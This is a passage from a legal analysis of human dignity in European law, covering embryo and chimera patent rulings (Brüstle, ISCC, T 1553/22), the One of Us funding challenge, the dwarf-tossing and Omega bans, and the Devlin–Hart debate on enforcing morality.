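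The judges said that they were interpreting a legal text, not addressing medical or ethical questions. They inferred from the Directive's recital on the dignity and integrity of the person that the legislators had wanted to exclude any patent that could affect respect for human dignity. They concluded that "human embryo" must therefore be understood "in a wide sense". This reasoning assumes that a newly fertilised egg has a dignity that a patent could offend, which was part of what was in dispute.

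The Court treated the following as human embryos:

- a human egg from the moment of fertilisation, if fertilisation starts the development of a human being;
- an unfertilised human egg into which someone has transplanted the nucleus of a mature human cell;
- an unfertilised human egg that someone has stimulated to divide by parthenogenesis, which means without sperm.

The Court of Justice counted the unfertilised eggs as embryos because, according to the written observations it had received, they could begin to develop into a human being just as a fertilised egg can. It left the German court to decide whether stem cells taken from an embryo a few days old were themselves embryos.

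On the other questions, the Court agreed with the Enlarged Board in WARF and cited its decision, so the conflicting interpretations that WARF had feared did not arise. Research has different aims from industry, but a patent gives its owner commercial rights, so the exclusion covers research that is the subject of a patent application. An invention is also unpatentable if it requires the prior destruction of embryos, however long ago they were destroyed and whatever the claims say.

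BioNews, a British news service on genetics and fertility, reports that the German court eventually upheld an amended version of Brüstle's patent. The judges concluded that the stem cells themselves could not develop into a human being.

### International Stem Cell: the definition narrows

International Stem Cell Corporation, an American company, applied for two British patents. One covered stem cells from parthenotes, which are eggs activated chemically or electrically without sperm. The other covered synthetic corneas grown from such cells. The UK Intellectual Property Office refused both applications in August 2012 because the Court had held in Brüstle that parthenotes were embryos.

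The company appealed to the High Court in London. The court explained that a mammalian parthenote can never develop to term because it lacks the paternal DNA needed to form the tissue that supports an embryo in the womb. Human parthenotes had survived for only about five days. The High Court thought that excluding them from patents struck no balance at all between encouraging research and protecting dignity. It asked the Court of Justice whether an egg that cannot become a human being is still a "human embryo".

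The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the definition of a human embryo in *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014). It kept the phrase from *Brüstle* about an organism "capable of commencing the process of development of a human being", but held that an unfertilised egg meets this description only if it has "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being". Starting to divide is not enough.

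The Court explained that the observations submitted in Brüstle had indicated that parthenotes could develop into human beings, whereas all the parties who submitted observations now agreed that they could not. It did not say that it had made a mistake in 2011. According to the Kluwer Patent Blog's *Patentability of biotechnological inventions before the CJEU* (2014), the Advocate General had already written in his Opinion that it was reasonable to assume that the earlier observations had misled the Court about the capacity of parthenotes. He regarded parthenotes as fundamentally different from eggs with a transplanted nucleus.

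The legal scholars Minssen and Nordberg call the judgment a crucial limitation of Brüstle. The limitation is conditional, because national courts must decide whether an egg has the inherent capacity, based on knowledge that international medical science has sufficiently tested. If scientists learned to make a parthenote develop fully by modifying its genes, the modified parthenote could again count as an embryo. The company had foreseen this and amended its applications to exclude such modifications.

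The new test also leaves an inconsistency, because the Court applied it to unfertilised eggs but continued to treat fertilised ones as embryos at every stage. A fertilised egg with a fatal defect may have no more chance of becoming a human being than a parthenote, yet it probably still counts as an embryo under the wording of the two judgments.

### The criticism of Brüstle and its defence

The main criticism of Brüstle is that the Court got the science wrong. Managing IP's *Brüstle debunked*, a guest article in a trade magazine, describes the Court's view of parthenotes as "rubbish". It adds that the French, Swedish and British governments complained about the scientific information in the case. The Commission said that the submissions had proved wrong in the light of scientific developments, but the article questions whether any developments were needed to show this.

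This criticism is sound but applies only to parthenotes, and the Court corrected that part of the ruling within about three years. The criticism does not affect the rule that a fertilised egg is an embryo, or the rule on prior destruction, which mattered more to most researchers at the time because they worked with cells from fertilised eggs. BioEdge's *European Court of Justice bans embryo patents* reports that stem cell specialists were furious about the ruling, which one called "unfortunate" after years of work to turn European research into treatments. They objected to losing patents, and a better account of parthenotes in 2011 would have answered only part of that objection.

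Defenders of the ruling emphasised dignity and the alternatives to embryonic stem cells. In *Banning commercial use of human embryos*, Agius (2011), a theologian and member of the Commission's ethics advisory group, called the ruling a small but significant step in the right direction. He argued that adult stem cells and cells from umbilical cord blood already offered real medical possibilities and were widely accepted on ethical grounds, but that embryonic research had overshadowed them. A patent lawyer quoted in *EU High Court Bans Patents On Human Embryo Stem Cells For Commerce* (Standeford, 2011) agreed that stem cells could be obtained in other ways but expected the ruling to affect some research.

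The ruling can also be defended on legal grounds that do not depend on any view about embryos. The legislators chose a categorical exclusion, which would have achieved very little if applicants could avoid it by leaving embryos out of their claims. This argument supports the ruling on prior destruction. It offers less support for the wide definition, since a single narrow definition across the EU would have been just as effective at preventing inventors from seeking out the most permissive state.

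### How the Office applies the exclusion now

The European Patent Office is not bound by the Court of Justice, but its current practice combines its own rulings with the Court's. Under the *List of exceptions (Rule 28)* in its Guidelines for examiners, an application that concerns human embryonic stem cells, or products derived from them, falls outside the exclusion if it has a filing date, or a valid earlier priority date, on or after 5 June 2003 and the invention can be carried out with stem cells from parthenotes.

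The date follows from the WARF ruling that only methods available at filing count. The Office accepts that, from June 2003, a specialist could obtain the cells from parthenotes. This helps applicants only because parthenotes no longer count as embryos. Under the 2011 definition, this method would have been another prohibited use of an embryo.

Suppose a company invented a way of growing heart muscle from human embryonic stem cells. If it applied for a patent in 2001, the Office would have to refuse, because the cells then came only from destroyed embryos. If it applied in 2005, the Office could grant the patent, provided that the method also works with cells from parthenotes. The company could qualify even if its own experiments used only cells from a destroyed embryo, but it must delete those experiments from the description or mark them clearly as not part of the claimed invention.

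One change in a definition therefore reopened patenting for much of the field, including inventions that are not about parthenotes. It also made drafting somewhat more important again, after both the Enlarged Board and the Court had tried to reduce its importance. But however carefully the application is worded, the applicant must now be able to point to a real method that spares embryos.

The cut-off matters less each year. A patent application must be filed within a year of its priority date, and the patent lasts twenty years from filing, so patents from before the cut-off would have expired by mid-2024. The exclusion still affects inventions that work directly on embryos. Patent Docs' *EPO Clarifies Extent to Which Methods Involving Use of Human Embryos* (2013) describes an application for a method of taking stem cells from an embryo without destroying it. The examiners still objected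 because they thought the decisive question was whether the method served a diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. Culture media and laboratory equipment designed for embryonic cells are not excluded as such, because making them does not normally require embryos.

New techniques continue to raise questions about the definition. Stanford Law School's *Brüstle to ISCC* (2025) considers in vitro gametogenesis, which produces eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory. It concludes that such inventions probably fall outside the exclusion as long as nobody creates an embryo.

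### Research and EU funding

None of these rulings made research on embryos illegal. The Court said in Brüstle, and again in 2014, that the Directive does not regulate the use of embryos in research, so research remained lawful wherever national law allowed it. Even Germany, with its strict embryo protection law, let scientists import embryonic stem cells for important research if the cells were derived before May 2007 from surplus fertility-treatment embryos. Scientists there could therefore work legally with cells that the exclusion might make unpatentable.

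*European Court Protects Human Embryos*, published by C-Fam, an American anti-abortion group that opposes embryo research, also conceded that the Brüstle ruling did not protect embryos from destruction in non-commercial research. It quoted a campaigner who expected the Commission to review the EU's research programme in light of the judgment.

The next step was a European citizens' initiative, which lets at least a million EU citizens invite the Commission to propose a law. "One of Us", registered in 2012, called for the EU to stop funding research, public health and development aid activities that presuppose the destruction of human embryos, and also opposed the funding of abortion. Agence Europe's *General Court finds in favour of Commission, which decided not to take* gives the total as 1.7 million signatures from 18 member states. In its court application, One of Us (2014) listed the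 three changes it wanted to EU law, including a clause in the EU's financial rules to forbid any such spending and an exclusion in Horizon 2020, the 2014–2020 research programme.

In May 2014, the Commission declined to propose anything. It replied that EU spending already had to respect human dignity and that the EU did not fund the destruction of embryos. The claim about funding was true only in a narrow sense. Under a policy the Commission had confirmed in 2006, the EU did not pay for destroying embryos to obtain stem cells, but it could pay for later work with those cells. The patent rule does not separate these steps, since Brüstle excludes from patenting any invention that depends on the earlier destruction of embryos.

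The organisers sued. According to C-Fam's *The European Citizens' Initiative One of Us challenges the European institutions*, they complained that the Commission had not responded to their assertion that the embryo is a human being. *The General Court confirms the decision of the Commission not to submit* (2018), published by the General Court of the European Union, summarises the ruling against them in case T-561/14. The court held that an initiative cannot oblige the Commission to propose a law. It would intervene only if the Commission had made a manifest error, and it found none. It ruled that the Commission could consider the embryo's dignity together with the need for stem cell research, which might lead to treatments for Parkinson's disease, diabetes and blindness.

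The organisers lost their appeal in case C-418/18 P (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court holds that the General Court did not err in upholding*, 2019). The judges held that the EU treaties let citizens "invite" a proposal, a right comparable to Parliament's and the Council's right to request one. In *The Commission's 'Communication' on a Successful European Citizens' Initiative before the Court*, the legal scholar Vogiatzis (2020) considers the judgment balanced. He welcomes the courts' willingness to review the Commission's reply at all, but notes that a test of manifest error catches only extreme and obvious mistakes.

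The EU courts therefore never decided whether human dignity forbids public funding of embryo research. Legislators had written an exclusion into patent law that left no room to weigh the medical benefits. No equivalent rule governed the Commission's choice whether to propose new funding laws, so it could weigh those benefits against the embryo's dignity. The campaigners could not get the courts to create such a rule.

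## Human-pig chimeras: extending the list on grounds of dignity

In the embryo cases, patent offices and courts argued over the meaning of a term in Rule 28(1). The University of Minnesota's application for a patent on pigs with human blood vessels raised a different problem, because the rule's list does not mention chimeras. In *T 1553/22* (2024), a board of appeal at the European Patent Office nevertheless treated the pigs as if they were listed and refused the patent. The board asked why the legislators had objected to certain other human-animal chimeras, and concluded that the same reason applied to these pigs.

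### Growing human blood vessels in a pig

Surgeons have far fewer donor organs than their patients need. Pigs could supply more, but the human immune system attacks pig organs, largely because of molecules on the lining of their blood vessels. The university wanted to breed pigs whose vessels and blood were human. The patent attorney Platt writes in *Not Exactly Babe* that surgeons could also use the vessels themselves, for instance to bypass a blocked artery without taking a vessel from the patient's leg.

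The claimed method has four steps:

1. Disable both copies of the ETV2 gene in a pig cell. Without this gene, a pig embryo forms no blood or vessels and dies after about 16 days.
2. Move the nucleus of that cell into a pig egg without a nucleus, and stimulate the egg to grow into a blastocyst, an embryo a few days old.
3. Inject human stem cells. The pig's own cells cannot make blood or vessels, so they leave a gap, or "niche", for the human cells to fill.
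4. Implant the blastocyst in a surrogate sow.

*Blastocyst complementation and interspecies chimeras in gene edited pigs* (Choe, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), a review by researchers at the university, reports that the method produced living animals when the added cells came from other pigs. With human cells, the researchers had examined only early embryos. The human cells formed vessel lining in those embryos, and the researchers found no human cells outside the blood and vessel tissues. They had not yet produced a live pig with human vessels.

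The Office's examiners refused the application in February 2022, relying on the general clause, Article 53(a), and on a passage about human dignity in the Biotech Directive. They concluded that the listed item on animals did not bar a patent, because the medical benefit outweighed the suffering. The board dismissed the university's appeal on 4 September 2024, and the reasons appeared online on 20 December, according to the European Patent Office's *T 1553/22 (Human-pig chimeras/UNIVERSITY OF MINNESOTA) of 04.09.2024* (2024).

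### Reasoning from the purpose of recital 38

Chimeras do appear in recital 38 of the Biotech Directive, which the Office uses as an aid to interpretation. The recital gives processes that "produce chimeras from germ cells or totipotent cells of humans and animals" as an example of what offends against human dignity. A totipotent cell can form a whole organism, including the placenta. The university used pluripotent cells, which can form every tissue of the body but not the placenta. It argued that the recital therefore did not cover its invention, and that the Office must read exclusions narrowly.

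The board agreed that the recital did not apply directly, but it refused to read exclusions narrowly by default. It relied on earlier rulings of the Enlarged Board, which had found no general principle of narrow reading in the Vienna Convention, the treaty on how to interpret treaties. An interpreter must first consider an exclusion's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and should read it narrowly only if these lead to that result. Barker Brettell's *EPO Board of Appeal provides rare and valuable guidance on interpretation of* concludes that exclusions "are not to be interpreted narrowly". This overstates the ruling, which still allows a narrow reading but no longer lets applicants assume one.

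The board then decided that the concern behind the recital was that human cells might join the animal's brain or become its eggs or sperm, and produce a chimera with "human or human-like capabilities". Totipotent cells could do this because they can form any type of cell. Pluripotent cells can also become nerve cells and germ cells, so the board held that the same reason applied and added "a further special case" to the list. Bird & Bird's *EPO Board of Appeal Decides Pig/Human Chimera Patent Offends Human Dignity* notes that scientists still debate where pluripotency ends and totipotency begins, which is another reason not to decide a case by which term is used for the cells.

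The board's reasoning is weakest where it identifies the recital's purpose. It cited no source for that purpose, and declined to consult the Directive's drafting history because it found the recital's wording clear. But clear wording does not reveal a purpose, and this wording did not cover the invention. The legislators may have objected to something else, such as mixing an animal with a human cell that could itself become a human being. Pluripotent cells would then fall outside the recital, much as parthenotes fell outside the definition of an embryo once the EU Court required an inherent capacity to develop into a human being.

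The dates give the board some support. The legislators adopted the Directive in July 1998, and scientists first reported isolating human embryonic stem cells that November. The legislators can hardly have meant to permit chimeras made from cells that nobody yet had in culture, so their silence about pluripotent cells is weak evidence either way.

The board also had to explain why a recital should count as evidence of morality. It said it had no authority to define morality arbitrarily and had to rely on existing legal principles and moral norms. The EU's member states had adopted the Directive, and the European Patent Convention's states had implemented it through the Convention, so the Directive's recitals showed that "a specific ethical value is generally accepted". The Harvard mouse board had also inferred European norms from legislation. However, recital 38 shows agreement only on the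 value of human dignity and on the chimeras it names. The board used its own reasoning to conclude that a pig with some human nerve cells offends that value, and the recital does not show that Europeans agree.

### The evidence about brains and germ cells

The board said that an objection needs conclusive evidence, by which it meant evidence that makes one version of the facts more likely than the other (the balance of probabilities). The evidence had to reflect what specialists knew at the application's effective date in 2016, though later publications could help show what they knew.

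The university argued that nobody had found human cells in the brain or germ line of such an animal, and that the worries in scientific articles were afterthoughts. The board replied that researchers had designed experiments to address those worries. *Interspecies Blastocyst Complementation and the Genesis of Chimeric Solid Human Organs* describes two of them. Kobayashi and colleagues switched on a gene in donor cells to steer them towards particular organs, and Hashimoto and colleagues disabled two genes to keep donor cells out of the brain and germ line. These experiments show that specialists took the possibility seriously, but both teams used mouse donor cells, so the results do not establish what human cells do in a pig.

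Three months before the university filed its application, *Ethical acceptability of research on human-animal chimeric embryos* (Mizuno, Akutsu and Kato, 2015) summarised a Japanese bioethics panel's views on such embryos. The application referred to the concern of "inadvertently giving birth to undesired human-porcine chimeras".

The university's best evidence was a 2014 article in which Rashid and colleagues were confident that no humanised pig would result. They expected human cells to make up less than 1% of a human-mouse chimera, but admitted they did not know why the share was so low. The board answered that the university's claims set no limit on the number of human cells. It also cited a study by Wu and colleagues, who injected ten human cells into each pig blastocyst and, two days later, found anywhere from 0 to 30. One type of human cell later formed several kinds of tissue in the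 pig embryos.

The university also said that human cells would struggle to survive in a pig, a claim with a sound biological basis. *Designer pigs for xenogeneic heart transplantation and beyond* lists several barriers between such distant species, including cell death and mismatches in the molecules that bind cells together. But researchers are trying to remove these barriers because the method works poorly otherwise. The review by Choe and colleagues describes genetic changes that help donor cells survive. As these changes succeed, applicants can rely less on the argument that the human cells would die.

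Once the board had accepted the risk as realistic, it put the burden on the university to prove that the invention avoided it, which an applicant will find hard to do. The university could show that human cells were absent from the early embryos it had examined, but, citing an article by some of the inventors, the board held that researchers must check each cell type, target organ and host species separately. The university would have to grow the chimeras further to settle the question for later stages, which is what raised the ethical concern.

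### "Not excluded" and the balance of probabilities

The board's summary of its decision sets a stricter test than its reasoning does. According to the summary, a chimera offends human dignity if "it is not excluded" that human cells reach the brain or germ line and give the animal human-like capabilities. The reasoning requires "a realistic possibility rather than only a hypothetical one", established on the balance of probabilities.

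The test in the reasoning is coherent, because a possibility can be a fact that needs proof. Suppose that human cells reach the brain in one pig out of twenty. Any given pig is then unlikely to be affected, but a board could be almost certain that the risk is real. "Not excluded", taken literally, is a different test. Scientists can rarely exclude anything, so an applicant could lose because of a risk that nobody had shown to be more than theoretical.

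Even the test in the reasoning is easy to meet. Under that test, Greenpeace would have had a much better chance against the patent on herbicide-resistant plants, because the patent's owners had admitted that some harm was possible.

The board also proved only part of what its summary requires. It found that human cells might enter the pigs' brains, but not that the pigs might think or behave like humans as a result. It relied on an article by Hashimoto's team, who had written that human-like intelligence in mice "may seem unlikely", though they could not rule it out. This missing finding matters less for the germ line, where the concern is that the animal might pass on human traits.

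### The refusal to weigh medical benefit

The university asked the board to take account of the invention's value for transplant patients. The board recognised its importance but refused to weigh it against the moral objections, because such balancing applies only under the general clause alone or under the item on animals. For inventions that offend human dignity as such, it repeated the conclusion of the WARF embryo case that there is no discretion. The board therefore never compared the benefits with the moral hazard, although IPKat's *Board of Appeal finds that human/pig chimeras are a risk to human* reports that it found the benefits insufficient to overcome that hazard.

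The legislators had expressly listed uses of embryos but had not decided about pluripotent chimeras. The board added such chimeras to the list by interpretation and used the list as its reason for not weighing the benefits. If it had applied only the general clause, the university could have relied on the medical benefits that had persuaded the examiners in the animal-suffering test.

One defence is that dignity is inviolable, so no benefit can justify violating it. That argument is stronger when a violation is certain than when it is only possible. Regulators often accept a small risk of serious harm for a large benefit, and it is not obvious that they should treat a small risk to dignity differently. The article *Patent Adaptation and the Construction of Special Rights* describes the case as extending the ethical controversy from animal suffering to human dignity. In practice, this means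 applicants lose the chance to argue that the benefit outweighs the harm.

### Whether a narrower claim would have passed

The board objected that the claims did not limit the number of human cells or exclude animals with human cells in the brain or germ line. The university said it only intended to make vessels, but the board considered what the claimed method could produce. The Office's rule that possible abuse does not bar a patent did little to help the university, because following its instructions could produce a pig with human brain cells. No one would have to misuse the method, as a forger misuses a copying machine to make banknotes.

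The board expressly left open whether a claim with safeguards would be patentable. The university would have struggled to write one because its application described no technique for keeping human cells out of the brain or germ line. Hashimoto's technique appeared only in 2019. Kobayashi's was available in time, but it steers cells towards organs that develop from the embryo's inner layer. The university wanted the human cells to form blood, which develops from the middle layer, so the technique would have led them away from that tissue.

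Another option was a disclaimer, a phrase that excludes something from a claim. Boult Wade Tennant's *Offending life and human dignity?* advises applicants to include suitable limitations or disclaimers. Holly IP (2014) reports that the Office can accept a disclaimer of unpatentable matter even if the original application did not contain it, and that one board allowed the words "provided that the cells are not human embryonic stem cells". That phrase excludes a starting material, which the user can choose, whereas a disclaimer of pigs with human brain cells would exclude a result that the university had not shown how to prevent. Disclaimers can also fail. Mondaq's *The EPO clarifies the extent to which methods involving the use of* reports that, in an embryo case, a board rejected one for "industrial and commercial uses".

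A stricter limit might have succeeded. According to Platt, restricting the claims to parthenogenetic pig blastocysts, which develop without sperm, "was seen as a possible solution" at the examiners' hearing. The application stated that such embryos die within eight weeks, so no chimera could be born. But with that restriction, the university would have had no patent protection for the pigs it wanted to breed.

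In the United States, the university obtained a patent with a single claim, which covers pig cells and early embryos that lack ETV2 and does not mention human cells. Barker Brettell thinks ordinary patent objections probably explain the narrow scope, because American patent law has no morality bar. A similar claim in Europe would probably have survived the dignity objection, since it involves no human cells. But the university asked the board to consider only one set of claims, whereas Harvard had saved part of its patent by offering a fallback claim limited to mice.

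### The rule in the Office's Guidelines

Patent attorneys have mostly treated the decision as useful guidance on drafting. Meshaka (2025), in *The European Patent Office outlines a fragile ethical frontier*, doubts that it provides enough protection. Writing for Inf'OGM, a French news service on genetically modified organisms, he calls morality and ordre public "an uncertain safeguard" because economic and political forces can change ethical standards. The decision partly supports his doubt, since it leaves open whether a better-drafted claim to a human-pig chimera could succeed.

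The European Patent Office has since made the rule more general. The 2025 edition of its Guidelines mentioned only the chimeras named in recital 38. The current online edition also excludes "any human-animal chimeras" in which human cells have a realistic possibility of entering the brain or germ line. Its omission of the words "not excluded" helps applicants, but it also omits the condition about human-like capabilities.

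That omission could decide a case. Suppose a company transplants human nerve cells into the brains of mice to test drugs for Parkinson's disease, and applies for a patent on the mice. Human cells are certain to enter the brain, so an examiner who follows the Guidelines literally would refuse the patent. Under the board's summary, the examiner would also have to ask whether the mice might acquire human-like capabilities, and the company could win by showing that they would not.

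## Dwarf-tossing and laser games: dignity against consent

The patent cases mostly concerned mice, embryos and pigs, which cannot consent. In France and Germany, by contrast, authorities have banned activities that all the adults taking part wanted to do, and courts upheld the bans because the activities offended human dignity. Because these bans forbade conduct, they are closer to Article 5 of the AI Act than patent refusals are.

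### Morsang-sur-Orge: dignity as part of public order

In July 1991, Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began appearing in "dwarf-tossing" shows run by the company Fun Production. Customers in discotheques threw him as far as they could onto an air bed while he wore protective clothing modelled on American football gear. On 25 October 1991, the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a show planned for that day. The interior minister then recommended that mayors ban such shows everywhere, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another in January 1992.

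Wackenheim and the company challenged both orders and won. The administrative tribunal in Marseille found that the show did not offend human dignity. The tribunal in Versailles held that, even if it did, a mayor could not ban it without special local circumstances. The Los Angeles Times' *France's 'Flying Dwarf' Wins Court's Support* reported that Wackenheim's agents expected him back at work the following month. Both towns appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

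French law gave mayors a general power to protect "good order", safety, security and public health. Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, advised the court as its *commissaire du gouvernement*, a member who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide. He thought the usual grounds for a ban were missing. The danger to Wackenheim and the public was slight. Under a precedent from 1933, a mayor could ban an event for fear of disorder only if the police could not cope, and a few protests in Morsang-sur-Orge did not meet that standard. If a few protests were enough, Frydman said, pressure groups of every kind would try to use the mayor's powers. The show was not a crime either, so the bans depended on dignity alone.

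Frydman had little doubt that the show offended human dignity. Customers, often drunk, picked Wackenheim up by a handle like a suitcase and treated him as an object. The organisers chose him for his dwarfism as well as his light weight. Their advertising drew attention to his dwarfism, and Frydman thought this appealed to a feeling that some people are second-class human beings. The French association of people of short stature and Mimie Mathy, a well-known actress with dwarfism, had protested.

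Earlier rulings had allowed mayors to protect public morality. In 1924, the court upheld a ban on a boxing match because of its brutality, and in 1959 it allowed mayors to ban immoral films where local circumstances justified it. Frydman proposed dropping this condition for live shows because nobody checks them nationally. A national authority licenses films, so a mayor has to consider only what is particular to the town.

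The Conseil d'État adopted this solution in *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995). It held that respect for human dignity is a component of public order, and that a mayor may ban an attraction that offends it even without special local circumstances. The show offended dignity "by its very object" because it used a person with a disability as a projectile and presented him as disabled. It made no difference that Wackenheim was well protected and took part freely for pay. His freedom to work did not rule out a ban, because nothing less could prevent the offence. Frydman had treated dignity as part of public morality, but the judges tied it directly to public order and did not mention morality.

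The ruling gives mayors the power to ban but does not require them to use it. Frydman admitted that this was awkward, since dignity does not change from one town to the next and all of France's 36,000 mayors ought logically to reach the same result. He would have preferred a national system of control.

Frydman also considered the risk of censorship. He noted that a century earlier, erotic shows had probably shocked the French more than fairground displays of people with unusual bodies, and that the order had since reversed. He still expected dignity to remain a narrow concept that excluded pornography, with mayors using their power with restraint and judges correcting abuses. But the Conseil d'État later extended the concept to speech. The French textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* describes a controversial order of January 2014 in which the court stopped a show by the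 comedian Dieudonné, citing a serious risk of grave offences against values that included dignity.

The ruling remains well known in France. In October 2025, the town of Morsang-sur-Orge marked the ruling's thirtieth anniversary with several days of events on respect for human dignity (Morsang-sur-Orge, 2025).

### Wackenheim's complaint to the United Nations

Wackenheim made his own argument from dignity. According to Frydman, he told the press that he had been lonely and unemployed before Fun Production hired him. The job gave him 20,000 francs a month, a place in a troupe and, for the first time, real ambitions. He added that the interior minister, who had put him out of work, could hardly offer him another job, since the police had a minimum height. Frydman called the argument morally embarrassing but legally irrelevant because, he said, dignity was an absolute concept and could not depend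 on each person's own view of it.

After the ruling, Fun Production gave up the shows. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, declared Wackenheim's case inadmissible in October 1996. He then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) records his claim that there was no work for people with dwarfism in France, and that his job could not offend dignity because "dignity consists in having a job". His lawyer asked whether mayors were to become "censors of public morality", and pointed out that French society tolerated much that was truly violent.

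The Committee never ruled directly on whether dignity can override a person's consent. It rejected most of the complaint on procedural grounds, leaving only the claim of discrimination. Wackenheim had not raised his right to private life in the French courts, for instance, so the Committee could not consider it. France also pointed out that the Covenant does not protect freedom of employment.

On that claim, the Committee found that France had objective and reasonable grounds for a ban that affected only people with dwarfism, because they were "the only persons capable of being thrown". It also accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, and that the considerations of dignity behind it were compatible with the Covenant. Even if France had similar grounds to ban other activities, its failure to do so did not make this ban discriminatory.

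The Committee's explanation is factually doubtful, because customers could also throw a small adult without dwarfism. Frydman had given a more convincing explanation, that the audience came to see someone with dwarfism. France made a similar point when it told the Committee that the indignity came from the performers' physical characteristics. But this strengthens the discrimination complaint, since it means Wackenheim lost his job because of how audiences regarded people like him. The Committee did not address that difficulty.

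### Omega: dignity as one state understands it

The German case concerned a laser game in which nobody was degraded in this way. In August 1994, the company Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser devices shaped like sub-machine guns. Some residents had objected before it opened, and the police authority had warned Omega that it would ban any game of "playing at killing" people. Omega replied that players would aim only at fixed sensors. The authority then found that they also aimed at sensors on each other's jackets. In September, it banned games with human targets and set a fine of 10,000 German marks for each game played in breach of the ban. It argued that simulated killing trivialised violence and offended values prevailing in public opinion.

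Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law* reproduces the judgment that followed. The German courts upheld the order. The Federal Administrative Court said that a game can offend dignity without degrading any player, because it can awaken or strengthen an attitude that denies other people's right to respect. It added that nobody can waive such a basic principle for entertainment.

The case also involved EU law, because Omega had come to use equipment from Pulsar, a British company that lawfully offered the same game in the United Kingdom. The ban therefore restricted Pulsar's freedom to provide services in another member state. The EU treaty allows such restrictions on grounds of public policy, but the German judges were unsure whether a state could rely on a view of dignity that other states did not share. They referred the question to the EU Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling.

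The *Opinion of Advocate General Stix-Hackl in Case C-36/02* (2004) advised that a serious danger to human dignity could justify the restriction. In October 2004, the European Court of Justice agreed. It held that respect for dignity is a general principle of EU law, and that it does not matter that Germany protects dignity as an independent fundamental right. A restriction need not reflect "a conception shared by all Member States" of how to protect a right.

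The Court set limits on this freedom:

- A state cannot decide alone what public policy covers. EU courts interpret the term strictly and can review how a state uses it.
- There must be "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society".
- The ban must be necessary, and no less restrictive measure may be able to achieve the same aim.

The Court upheld Bonn's order because it banned only the version with human targets, so Omega could still offer games with fixed ones. The Court applied its other conditions lightly. It asked for no evidence that the game changed players' attitudes, did not discuss milder measures such as an age limit, and largely accepted the German courts' view of what dignity required in Germany. The judgment is therefore good authority for a state's right to choose its own level of protection, but it gives little guidance on how serious a threat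 to dignity has to be.

In Omega, Germany could follow its own constitution because no EU law regulated laser games. Seven years later, in the embryo case Brüstle, the Court imposed a single definition of "human embryo" on the whole Union, because the EU's legislators had put that term into a common law. According to *L'essentiel du droit administratif général*, the essence of dignity does not allow different assessments from one French town to another, yet under Omega it allows them from one country to another. This makes sense as a division of powers, but it is hard to reconcile with Frydman's claim that dignity is absolute.

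Dignity can count against a state's own moral views. *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* (Cole, 2026) cites the Court's April 2026 finding that a Hungarian law restricting content about homosexuality and gender identity ran counter to respect for human dignity.

### Makeleio and Zougla: no penalty without a clear law

In France and Germany, officials used general clauses to forbid a particular activity before it took place or continued. Greece's broadcasting regulator instead fined two internet news portals, Makeleio and Zougla, for broadcasts that violated human dignity, an offence the law had not clearly defined. According to *Makeleio* (Ćapeta, 2025), the Advocate General's opinion in the case, the portals argued that the legislation was not aimed at news sites that also broadcast video. Greece's highest administrative court asked the EU Court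 of Justice for guidance.

The background was the EU's directive on audiovisual media, *Directive 2010/13/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010). Article 6(1) requires states to keep incitement to violence or hatred out of audiovisual media services, "without prejudice to" the states' obligation to respect and protect human dignity. The Greek rules on dignity applied to media service providers but not to internet broadcasters.

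The Court gave judgment on 26 June 2025. As Cole explains, it held that videos in the online version of a newspaper can count as "programmes", so both portals were media service providers under the directive. Greece had therefore breached the directive by exempting internet broadcasters from the duty to respect dignity. EMR's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026), an overview by a German media law institute, explains that national courts must normally interpret national law in line with EU law, but could not use that duty to extend the Greek rules to internet broadcasters. Article 49(1) of the Charter requires the law to define offences and penalties, and Greek law had not made clear that the portals could be fined.

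Greece was thus in breach for failing to protect dignity online, but it could not remedy this by penalising the portals. The Bonn order avoided the problem because it specified exactly which game Omega was forbidden to run and imposed fines only for later games. The ruling suggests that, under a list such as Article 5 of the AI Act, which authorities enforce through heavy fines, a regulator could not punish a company for an unlisted practice merely because it offended the same values.

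### Devlin, Hart and Feinberg on harmless wrongs

British lawyers had argued since 1957 about whether a state may forbid conduct that injures nobody, a question that French and German courts later faced. That year, the Wolfenden Committee recommended that the criminal law stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private. Patrick Devlin, a judge, objected in a 1959 lecture, republished in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965). He argued that shared moral beliefs hold a society together just as its government does, so a society may defend them by law, as it defends itself against treason. His evidence that English law already enforced morals was that a victim's consent is generally no defence to a charge of serious assault.

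Frydman used the same example against Wackenheim, apparently without needing Devlin's theory. Yet Devlin's own test might not have supported the ban. He thought the law should treat something as immoral only if any twelve people chosen at random could be expected to condemn it unanimously after discussion. Politicians had condemned dwarf-tossing, but enough customers enjoyed it to fill discotheques, and the judges in Marseille saw no affront to dignity.

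The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He agreed that a society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence, but said this does not mean that a society falls apart whenever part of its morality changes. He found no evidence that tolerating unusual private conduct had that effect. He explained the rule on consent to assault instead as paternalism, the use of law to protect people from harming themselves. Hart also accepted that the law may protect people from offensive sights in public, but not from the distress of knowing what others do elsewhere, because people would then be free to do only what nobody minded.

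On Hart's view, Wackenheim should probably have won. Anyone who disliked the show could avoid the discotheque. Frydman did offer a paternalist argument, pointing out that the law makes drivers wear seat belts and motorcyclists wear helmets. But those rules prevent physical injury, and the Conseil d'État held that the mayor could ban the show even though Wackenheim was protected against injury. A paternalist case for the ban would therefore have to rest on his moral welfare. Devlin had argued that if the state may protect people's bodies against their own choices, it needs a reason not to protect their morals as well. Hart's supporters can answer that people disagree much less about what counts as a physical injury than about what counts as a degraded life.

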